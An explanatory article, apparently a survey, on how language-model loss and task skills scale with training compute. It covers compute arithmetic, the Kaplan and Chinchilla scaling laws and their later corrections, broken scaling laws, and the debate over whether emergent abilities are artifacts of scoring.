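# Do AI capabilities improve smoothly with training compute?

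## What do compute, loss and capability mean, and what would "smooth" improvement be?

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. The network is a mathematical function with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers. Developers have made these models more capable partly by training larger networks on more text, which takes more computation. Researchers disagree about how regular this improvement is. They can measure a model's average error at predicting text or its success at tasks such as adding numbers or repairing a program, and these measures need not improve in the same way.

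The dispute matters to anyone who has to plan ahead. A company wants to know what an expensive training run will produce. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that an AI's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities would be harder to handle if it appeared suddenly than if people saw it coming. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that AI developers should compare their models' prediction error and use it to inform shared safety standards. Such standards would be more useful the more closely prediction error tracks what models can do.

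### One training step

A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. They start at random values, and a computer then changes them by repeating the same short procedure, called the training step, hundreds of thousands of times. Nobody sets them by hand or types in facts about language or the world.

Before training, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a list of 50,257 tokens. In each training step, the computer takes a batch of passages. At every position in every passage, the network receives the tokens so far and outputs a probability for each token on the list being next. The computer then looks up the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next in the passage. From all these probabilities it calculates a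 single number, the loss, which is high when the network gave the actual tokens little probability. It then works backwards through the network to calculate, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Finally, it moves every parameter a tiny distance in the direction that lowers the loss and fetches the next batch.

The larger of the two models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), built at the Allen Institute for AI and its partner universities, illustrates the scale of training. It has 32 billion parameters. Each step of its main training stage used 1,024 passages of 8,192 tokens, or about 8.4 million tokens. The stage covered 5.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 656,000 steps, and took a little over six weeks on up to 1,024 processors.

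### The loss, by hand

The loss is the average, over all the tokens predicted, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token, that the model predicts "I" from a marker at the start of the text, and that it gives the following invented probabilities.

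| Actual token | Probability the model gave it | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| like | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The last column adds up to 10.13, and dividing by four gives a loss of 2.53. Some authors prefer perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. Here it is about 12.6, meaning that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 12.6 tokens. Each can be calculated from the other, and "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

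A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.8, and an untrained network starts near that value. Because the loss is logarithmic, the change in loss depends on the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. If training raises the probability of "chocolate" from 0.02 to 0.04, the loss of the sentence falls from 2.53 to 2.36. Raising "like" from 0.40 to 0.80 would lower it by the same amount.

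Researchers normally report the loss on text that they kept out of training, because a network can memorise what it has trained on. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens for this. The loss also depends on which text they set aside and how it is split into tokens (longer tokens mean fewer predictions, each of them harder). If one model has a loss of 2.5 on one collection of text and another has a loss of 2.3 on a different collection, we can't tell from those numbers which model is better.

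### Counting compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training. For a standard language model a short formula estimates it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to produce its predictions, which is two operations. Working backwards to find how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds four. Kaplan and colleagues published this count in 2020, and researchers still use it, for instance in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test bed for methods of analysing scaling.

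Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published all the numbers needed to check it. Their largest model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The team itself reported this figure. The same calculation for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴, roughly 36 times less.

The formula is an approximation. It leaves out computation that grows with the length of the passage, and it has to be adjusted for "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, notes that the full parameter count misstates the compute these models use, so one has to count only the active parameters.

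Because the formula is a product, different models can use the same amount of compute. A model with half as many parameters as Meta's largest, trained on twice as many tokens, would have used the same 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations but been a different network. The total is also the same whether the tokens came from chemistry papers or football forums.

### From a base model to a skill

Everything so far describes pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a large body of data. This produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but, as the Llama Team remark, does not yet follow instructions. It learns to do that in post-training, when developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader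 scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring ones more probable. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days training their larger base model and about nine days post-training the first version that reasons step by step. Pretraining loss measures only the base model, and Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

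A finished model also uses compute every time it answers. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* contrast this test-time compute with training compute. A developer can increase test-time compute without changing the model's parameters, by having it write out long reasoning before its answer or produce many answers to choose from. Each token of an answer takes about two operations per parameter, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning from a 32-billion-parameter model take around 6 × 10¹⁴ operations. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 took as much compute as 1.5 billion such answers. A test score therefore depends on both the model's training and how much computation the tester allowed it.

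A skill, or capability, is something a model can do reliably on a class of tasks. Researchers test it with a downstream task, which differs from the next-token prediction the model was trained on. For example, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small language models to predict the next token in records of human chess games, and then tested them on chess puzzles. The loss measured how well a model predicted the moves people had played, whereas a model solved a puzzle only if every move it chose was correct. A model could lower its loss by predicting typical human blunders, but this would not help it solve puzzles.

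Any one test covers a narrow range, so some researchers combine many. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on 41 standard tests, or benchmarks, into one number. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that were tested on several of them, and gives higher scores to models that do better on the harder ones. An ECI value is abstract by itself, so Epoch AI also fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark that converts the value into an expected score on that benchmark.

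*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that equal steps in a benchmark score or in the ECI need not be equal steps in ability. For example, someone who gets six questions out of ten right is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four. A curve on such a chart can therefore bend because ability is improving at a different rate or because each point on the scale represents a different amount of ability.

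### What is on the horizontal axis

Charts of AI progress often look alike while plotting quite different things from left to right.

Some charts follow one network through one training run. The horizontal axis is the number of training steps, and each point is the same network at a different step. Such a chart can show when the network learned a skill during training.

Other charts compare separately trained networks, each started from its own random parameters. Each point is a finished model, and training compute is on the horizontal axis. Shen and colleagues did this with chess models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, at eleven levels of compute. A scaling law is a formula fitted to many such points. If a skill is missing at one point and present at the next, the chart shows that the larger run produced it, but not whether it appeared early or late in that run, or suddenly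 or gradually.

These two kinds of chart are easy to confuse because both can be labeled "compute". Each pretraining step of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 uses about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, so relabeling its steps as compute doesn't change the shape of the curve. But two different networks may have used equal compute, such as a large one halfway through training and a small one at the end of its training.

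The last option for the horizontal axis is calendar time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) worked with Tom Cunningham, a colleague at the evaluation group METR, to plot the loss of OpenAI models against their release dates. Between releases, a company may use more compute, but it may also find better data and better methods that reach the same result with less compute (algorithmic progress). A plot against dates doesn't separate these effects, so a steady line could come from steady growth in compute, or from a slowdown in compute growth offset by better methods. Raschka, writing about the same OpenAI data, wished for a version with training compute on the horizontal axis.

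### Three meanings of "smooth"

People who say that capabilities improve smoothly may mean that there are no jumps, so a little more compute brings only a little more skill. This is hard to check with separately trained models, because each one gives a score at only one level of compute. If one model scores 5% and the next, trained with ten times the compute, scores 50%, we can't tell whether the rise between them was sudden or steady without training models with intermediate amounts of compute.

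"Smooth" may also mean that a skill never gets worse as models grow. This definition allows sudden jumps upward but rules out any decline, even a gradual drop in score from 60% to 50%.

In practice, the most important meaning of "smooth" is that improvement is predictable. Someone who has only the results of smaller models can state a larger model's score, within a stated margin, before anyone trains it. This depends on the forecaster's data and methods as well as on the curve. Even an abrupt change can be predictable. For example, a kettle that switches itself off at 100 °C does so abruptly, but anyone with a thermometer can predict when. CSET likewise treats suddenness and unpredictability as separate elements in the usual idea of an emergent ability, which is a skill that smaller models lack, larger models have, and no one could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

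The reverse case, a curve with no jumps that nobody can predict, takes only a little arithmetic. Imagine two skills, A and B, and a test of 100 questions for each. The expected score follows

score = 100% / (1 + e^(−3(x − m)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute and m is the point at which the model gets half the questions right. Let m be 25 for skill A and 27 for skill B. Both curves rise without a break or a dip, and both obey a tidy rule: ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 20.

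| Training compute (operations) | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.01% | under 0.001% |
| 10²⁴ | 4.7% | 0.01% |
| 10²⁵ | 50% | 0.2% |
| 10²⁶ | 95% | 4.7% |
| 10²⁷ | 99.8% | 50% |

A developer whose largest model so far used 10²² operations will almost certainly see zero right answers out of 100 on both tests, from that model and every smaller one. Those zeros can't show that a model with 10²⁶ operations will score near the top on A and only slightly above zero on B. On a test with 100,000 questions, the model at 10²² should get about twelve right on A and none on B, which would give the forecaster something to extrapolate from. Developers run into a version of this problem. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to use small, cheap models to choose how to train a large one, and had to develop substitute measures because small models can score no better than chance on some tasks.

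Do skills improve smoothly as training compute grows, and if so, in which of these senses? Can anyone say how many parameters, and how many tokens of what kind, produce a given skill?

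## How regularly does loss fall as training compute grows?

When developers pretrain a series of larger and larger models in a consistent way, the final loss falls along a simple curve. Researchers have found such curves in networks with fewer than a thousand parameters and in a series whose largest model had 2.8 trillion parameters. The curves are regular enough to use in planning a training run, but their constants depend on the data and the training method. Mistakes about those constants have led companies to build models of the wrong size.

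### From Baidu to Chinchilla

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu Research trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They took subsets of each training set, roughly doubling the size each time until the largest was hundreds of times bigger than the smallest, and looked for the best network at each size. In all four fields the error followed a power law over a wide range, so multiplying the data by a fixed factor always cut the error by the same percentage. A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, and the exponent gives its steepness. For language models that predicted whole words, the exponent was about 0.066, so doubling the text lowered the loss by 4.4%.

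Better network designs moved the line down but didn't make it steeper. The power law didn't hold for very small datasets. Image classifiers trained on fewer than about 25 images per category did little better than guessing. With enough data, Hestness and colleagues expected loss to reach a floor that no model could get below, though they had reached one only in toy problems.

Kaplan and colleagues extended this to transformers, the network design that most language models now use. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They found power laws in parameters, in data and in compute. The law for compute, provided that the developer divides it well between model size and data, is

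L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C is training compute and C₀ is a constant. This fitted their results over eight orders of magnitude, meaning that the largest amount of compute was about a hundred million times the smallest. They saw no bend at the upper end, although they noted that the loss must flatten out eventually.

With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, which is about a million. The formula has no minimum loss above zero, so it predicts that loss approaches zero as compute grows.

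Two years later, for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. From the results, they worked out the best way to use the amount of compute that had trained Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. They then trained a new model that way and named it Chinchilla.

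### Working out a model's loss

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula that separates the effects of size and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters are constants to fit. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. After "I really like", for example, even a perfect model can't always predict the writer's next word. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens. These two terms make up the reducible loss.

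The constants below come from a later correction, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, and 70 billion raised to the power 0.3478 is about 5,915. Dividing 482.01 by this gives a size penalty of 0.081. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and 1.4 trillion raised to the power 0.3658 is about 27,740, which gives a data penalty of 0.075. The Gopher column is calculated the same way.

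| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor, E | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Size penalty | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Data penalty | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Gopher and Chinchilla used roughly equal amounts of compute. Chinchilla's smaller size raised its loss a little, but its additional training data lowered the loss by more. For Gopher's compute budget, the corrected formula gives an optimal model of about 72 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, which is very close to Chinchilla.

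If a developer always divides compute in the best way, the formula reduces to a power law in compute plus the floor, with an exponent of αβ/(α+β), or 0.178. This exponent applies only to the part of the loss above the floor, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.05 of Kaplan and colleagues. Ten times the compute removes about a third of that part. For a model at Chinchilla's level, that third is 0.05, which is less than 3% of the total loss.

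In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) showed that the two exponents can describe much the same data. They used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models of the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had trained, then fitted a law without a floor. The exponent was 0.066 to 0.069, not far from the original. A formula without a floor can still fit small models because their losses are so far above it. At larger scales the omission matters, because a formula without a floor predicts that loss will fall by another 11% with every tenfold increase in compute, indefinitely.

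### Why the two studies disagreed about model size

Both teams found that loss falls smoothly with compute, but they disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and training data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model about 5.5 times larger and trained it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues would have multiplied both by about 3.2. If C is training compute, the best model size grows as C^0.73 in Kaplan's analysis and as C^0.50 in Hoffmann's.

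Developers had followed the earlier advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on 300 billion tokens, and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia was trained on only 270 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the earlier advice with their own by training a model of each recommended size with 10²¹ operations. The model sized according to their advice, with about 2.8 billion parameters, reached a lower loss than the one sized according to the earlier advice, with about 4.7 billion.

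They blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule, long enough for about 130 billion tokens, for every model. A tenth of the way through that schedule, the learning rate is still high, so the model's loss is higher than it would be at the end of a run planned for that length. Short runs therefore gave worse results than they could have, and Kaplan and colleagues underestimated the value of more data relative to larger models.

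Later work found a different main cause, which is that Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding out of their parameter counts. The embedding is a table at the start of a language model that holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out because the trends then looked cleaner. It is a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but Pearce and Song calculate that when the rest of the network has around 10 million parameters, the embedding has about the same number. The embedding also grows much more slowly than the rest, so leaving it out makes model size seem to grow faster than it does. Pearce and Song trained five tiny models, of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and fitted the results both ways. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embedding. Switching between the two teams' learning-rate schedules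 only moved it from 0.46 to 0.49, and in the opposite direction to the one Hoffmann and colleagues expected.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reached a similar answer by rerunning the older study and correcting its faults one at a time. On one of their two datasets, counting the compute of the network's last layer brought the exponent to 0.70. The warmup, an opening phase with a reduced learning rate, had been too long for small models, and shortening it then brought the exponent to 0.60. Finally, tuning the training settings separately for each model size brought it to 0.52.

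The two explanations overlap and the numbers now agree, so this dispute is largely settled. The dispute shows how a good fit can mislead. Kaplan and colleagues' results followed a straight line over the range they measured, but extrapolating that line led to bad recommendations for models a hundred times larger.

### How reliable are the constants?

The Chinchilla paper also had errors. Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The printed formula fitted these runs poorly. One reason was that the paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at a hundred billion tokens. The other reason, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, was that the program searching for the best constants had stopped too early.

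The early stop also produced implausibly narrow error bars. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, while the Chinchilla team had probably made fewer than 500. The early stop also made the fitted formula disagree with the paper's two other methods. The formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the other methods implied about 20, the ratio the team used to train Chinchilla. The corrected formula also gives about 20.

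Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the model sizes listed in the Chinchilla paper differed by up to 15.2% from the sizes they calculated from its descriptions of the networks. They refitted the law with three versions of the parameter counts, and the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 each time.

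They then deliberately introduced errors into the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio but left it constant as compute grew. Adding the same number to every count had a larger effect, because it changes the counts of small models proportionally far more than those of large ones. As the added number went from minus 40 million to plus 40 million, the exponent α rose from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio began to change with compute. Leaving out the embedding parameters distorts the counts in much the same way, which helps explain why that choice mattered so much in 2020.

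Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on the Chinchilla result. But they reanalysed the same 2022 training runs as Besiroglu and colleagues, so this evidence can show that the conclusion follows from those runs but leaves open whether 20 tokens per parameter is right for other data or other networks. Hoffmann and colleagues did repeat part of their analysis on other data, and the exponent for model size was 0.50 on another web dataset and 0.53 on computer code. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling studies, that the choice of equation, the training setup and the fitting method can each change a study's conclusions.

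Developers also have good reasons to ignore the ratio. It gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but a smaller model takes less compute each time someone uses it. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, for example, was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter.

### Too little data

The formula assumes that fresh text is always available. If a developer has only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and keeps making the model larger, the size penalty shrinks towards zero but the data penalty stays at 0.075, so the loss cannot fall below 1.89. Kaplan and colleagues measured this effect by training large models on small datasets and stopping when the loss on unseen text no longer improved. By their fitted law, a very large model can reach a loss of about 2.1 with 23 billion tokens, but only about 4.0 with 22 million. They estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five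 times the data to avoid a penalty.

Data needs grow quickly with model size under the Chinchilla recipe. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with one trillion parameters should train on 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on 216 trillion. A developer without enough text can train on the same text several times, but their study covered only runs of less than one full pass through the data. Counting repeated tokens as new ones in D therefore applies the formula outside the conditions it was fitted to.

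Loss can still fall regularly when models train on repeated data. Microsoft trained a series of models for several passes over its data, matching the amount of repetition across the series, and their final losses still followed a power law with a floor. But a law fitted at one level of repetition may not hold when the data is repeated more.

### Curves that bend

Even with plenty of data, the line may not stay straight. Hoffmann and colleagues found that their curve of lowest loss against compute bent slightly. Fitting its first, middle and last thirds separately gave different forecasts, and they suspected they were still overestimating how large the biggest models should be.

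Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that change slope. With one break it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x can be compute, parameters or data, and y can be the loss or a test score. Well below the break at d, the last bracket is close to 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. Well above it, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how sharp the turn is. Each further break adds another bracket as a factor, with three more constants. The formula can also describe "double descent", in which the error falls, rises for a while and falls again.

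Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough segments the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit to past results is weak evidence for it. They rely instead on forecasts of points left out of the fit, which they report were quite accurate.

However, no formula can find a break from data far below it. For example, if a break lies at 10²⁵ operations, with f = 0.25 and c₁ = 0.1, then at 10²³ operations the bracket differs from 1 by only about one part in a hundred million, and its effect on the curve is smaller still. A forecaster whose largest model used 10²³ operations would see a straight line. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) accordingly treats extrapolations from such formulas as inherently uncertain and criticises methods that give only a single best estimate.

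Ordinary pretraining loss can also bend away from a single power law in compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which compares training methods, fits loss with the sum of two power-law terms. The faster-falling term fades first, so the combined curve is steep at the start and flatter later.

### Forecasting a whole training run

The laws so far give only a model's final loss. At Meta, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, extended them to every point of a run. They built on earlier findings that loss curves from models of different sizes have nearly the same shape. To see this, one replaces the number of training steps with the fraction of the run completed, and divides each model's loss by its final loss, after subtracting the same offset from both. The curves then lie almost on top of one another. Once a researcher has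 measured this shared shape, Φ, on small models, the loss of a larger one follows:

loss at stage x = offset + Φ(x) × (predicted final loss − offset)

Φ falls to 1 at the end of the run, where the formula gives back the ordinary scaling law.

Bu and colleagues fitted this to models of 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters and forecast the entire loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%. They also applied it to MAI-Base-2, the largest model in Microsoft's series, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them for each token. The smaller models in the series used at most about 7 billion per token, so the forecast covered a roughly 130-fold increase in compute. Its average error was 0.34%, and its forecast of the final loss was within 0.3%.

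These results are impressive, but less so than they sound. Bu and colleagues made the MAI-Base-2 forecast after the run was over, using three early measurements from the run and a law for the final loss that Microsoft had already fitted. Errors also look small as a percentage of the whole loss because the floor makes up most of it. Microsoft's law has a floor of 0.696 and gives MAI-Base-2 a final loss of about 0.80, so an error of 0.3% is about 0.0024, or roughly 2% of the reducible loss, which is still close.

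The method also requires all models in a series to have the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the same optimiser (the rule that turns errors into parameter adjustments) and the same shape of learning-rate schedule. The developer has to rescale certain settings with the length of the run, and the models can't be too small. When Hestness and colleagues saw their larger language models drift above the line in 2017, they took it as a sign of poor settings, and retuning usually closed much of the gap. The smooth curve describes well-tuned models, so it is regular partly because developers work to tune them.

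The exponent also varies between model series. It is 0.177 for Microsoft's series, almost the same as the 0.178 from the corrected Chinchilla formula, but Bu and colleagues got 0.091 for a series of their own. Why loss should follow a power law at all is unresolved, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), though some theories derive the curve from the learning of many small skills.

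### What the loss doesn't tell us

The Chinchilla formula uses the number of parameters and training tokens to predict a model's average loss over all the tokens in a body of text. It has no terms for individual skills such as arithmetic, chess or French grammar, and an average can hide a large change in something rare. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and the probability a model gives those tokens rises from 1% to 99%. Its loss falls by ln(99)/10,000, or about 0.0005. That is a fifth of the error in the forecast for MAI-Base-2's final loss, so the model could fully gain the skill, suddenly or gradually, and the loss curve would look the same.

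A model with lower loss can still be worse at some tasks. On an exam-style test of 57 subjects, Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 but did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. No one could have identified those four from the formula. To forecast accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, Bu and colleagues had to fit a separate curve to their models' HellaSwag scores.

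## Do some skills appear suddenly in larger models, or does the scoring make it look so?

Pretraining loss falls steadily as models grow, but scores on particular tasks often don't improve as steadily. In 2022, researchers at Google and elsewhere described dozens of tasks on which small models and models ten times larger did no better than chance, but the largest models did well. A year later, a group at Stanford argued that these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Coarse scoring does create many of the jumps, but some remain under finer scoring. Even when a score improves smoothly, it can be just as hard to forecast as one that jumps.

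### Thresholds in early language models

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected the best-known examples of emergent abilities, which they defined as abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. This is now the usual definition. They inferred that nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. On a chart of score against training compute, scores stay near the level of guessing, then rise steeply.

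Most of the examples came from five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trains in much the same way. The testers mainly used few-shot prompting, where they put a few solved examples in the model's input before a new question, without training the model further.

| Task | Scores near zero or guessing | Scores clearly higher |
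|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers | Smaller GPT-3 models | GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters (2 × 10²² operations) |
| MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects | GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models up to about 10²² operations | The largest model in each of these families (3–5 × 10²³) |
| Word in Context, which asks whether a word means the same in two sentences | GPT-3 and Chinchilla models up to about 5 × 10²³ operations | PaLM with 540 billion parameters (2.5 × 10²⁴) |

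GPT-3's developers misjudged why their largest model failed the Word in Context test. They suspected the network's design or its training objective, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM kept the same general design and passed with about ten times the compute.

The threshold for a given skill varies between models. LaMDA needed 10²³ operations for the same arithmetic test, about five times as many as GPT-3. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than guessing, while a LaMDA model with 137 billion and a GPT-3 model with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's better training data and differences in design might explain this, though nobody had tested each difference separately.

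The charts also had few data points. In the MMLU comparison, the second-largest Gopher and Chinchilla models each had 7 billion parameters, while the largest had 280 billion and 70 billion, respectively. Scores rose from the level of random guessing to well above it somewhere in those gaps, but the data can't show how abruptly.

Many of the examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Two members of Wei's team sorted 210 of its tasks by hand, according to whether scores improved smoothly, jumped, stayed flat for every model or were too noisy to judge. They found no clear rule for which kinds of task show jumps. Some of the first examples had come from arithmetic, but a relatively small share of the arithmetic and mathematics tasks showed jumps.

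### How a smooth curve can look like a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposes that skills can seem to appear suddenly even though the models improve gradually.

Suppose that a model's loss on the tokens of correct answers falls smoothly as the model grows. Since loss is minus the natural logarithm of a probability, the probability of a typical correct token is p = e^(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that an answer has k tokens and the tester gives a point only if every one of them is right, a rule known as exact match. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

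accuracy ≈ p × p × … × p = pᵏ

The tester could instead count the wrong tokens. The expected number is k(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used a similar measure, token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer.

| Probability of each correct token, p | Loss per token | Accuracy, 5-token answer | Accuracy, 50-token answer | Expected wrong tokens out of 50 |
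|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% | practically 0% | 25 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 33% | 0.001% | 10 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |

As p, the model's chance of getting each token right, rises from 0.50 to 0.90, its average number of errors in a 50-token answer falls from 25 to 5, but it still gets only 0.5% of answers fully right. A tester who asked 100 questions would more likely than not see no right answers. When p rises to 0.99, the average falls to 0.5 errors and accuracy rises to 61%.

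This formula has no break. The apparent jump also depends on the experiment having a test too small to distinguish 0.5% from zero and too few large models to fill in the steep part of the curve.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge is false. If a model with p = 0.90 made all its mistakes in the same tenth of its answers, it would get 90% of the 50-token answers right rather than 0.5%. So pᵏ explains well why long answers tend to produce steep curves, but it is unreliable for calculating a particular model's score.

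Scoring can also make progress look sudden on multiple-choice questions, even though they don't require a long answer. The model gets the point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. If another option stays at 50%, the model can raise the correct one from 5% to 45% without improving its score. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo recommended the Brier score, which reflects such progress because it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest).

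### Testing the explanation

They first tried this on GPT-3, using the four sizes that OpenAI then offered to the public, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. As model size increased, accuracy on answers of four or five digits stayed near zero and then rose sharply. When the team scored the same answers by edit distance, the models improved steadily with size. The team also wrote more test questions, and on this larger test even the smallest model beat chance. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer, roughly as expected from pᵏ.

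This is good evidence that the small models had part of the skill, but weaker evidence of smooth improvement, because there were only four models. The largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next one, so a sudden change between those two sizes could have gone unnoticed.

Next, the team looked at BIG-bench, which had 39 preferred scoring methods. In an earlier list compiled by hand, claimed emergent abilities appeared under only four of them. Exact match and the all-or-nothing multiple-choice score accounted for more than 92% of the cases, partly because both are common in BIG-bench. As a more direct test, the team took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

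Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also point out that a few dramatic jumps could appear by luck, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring metrics and about ten model families give some 88,000 combinations.

Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted an image as "reconstructed" only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, larger networks seemed to acquire the ability abruptly. They also produced a jump in networks that recognise handwritten characters, by giving a point only when the network classified every image in a sequence correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule is enough to create a jump, but they can't show that scoring rules created the jumps in language models.

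The paper states that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

The paper's caution was wise, because Wei and colleagues had already found mixed evidence. On six BIG-bench tasks, they compared LaMDA's usual scores with its loss on the correct answers. The loss improved even among small models that scored no better than chance, which supports the mirage argument. But on the three tasks in which the model had to write out an answer, the loss also began to fall faster at about the model size where the score began to rise sharply, whereas the Stanford group's explanation assumes a loss with no such change.

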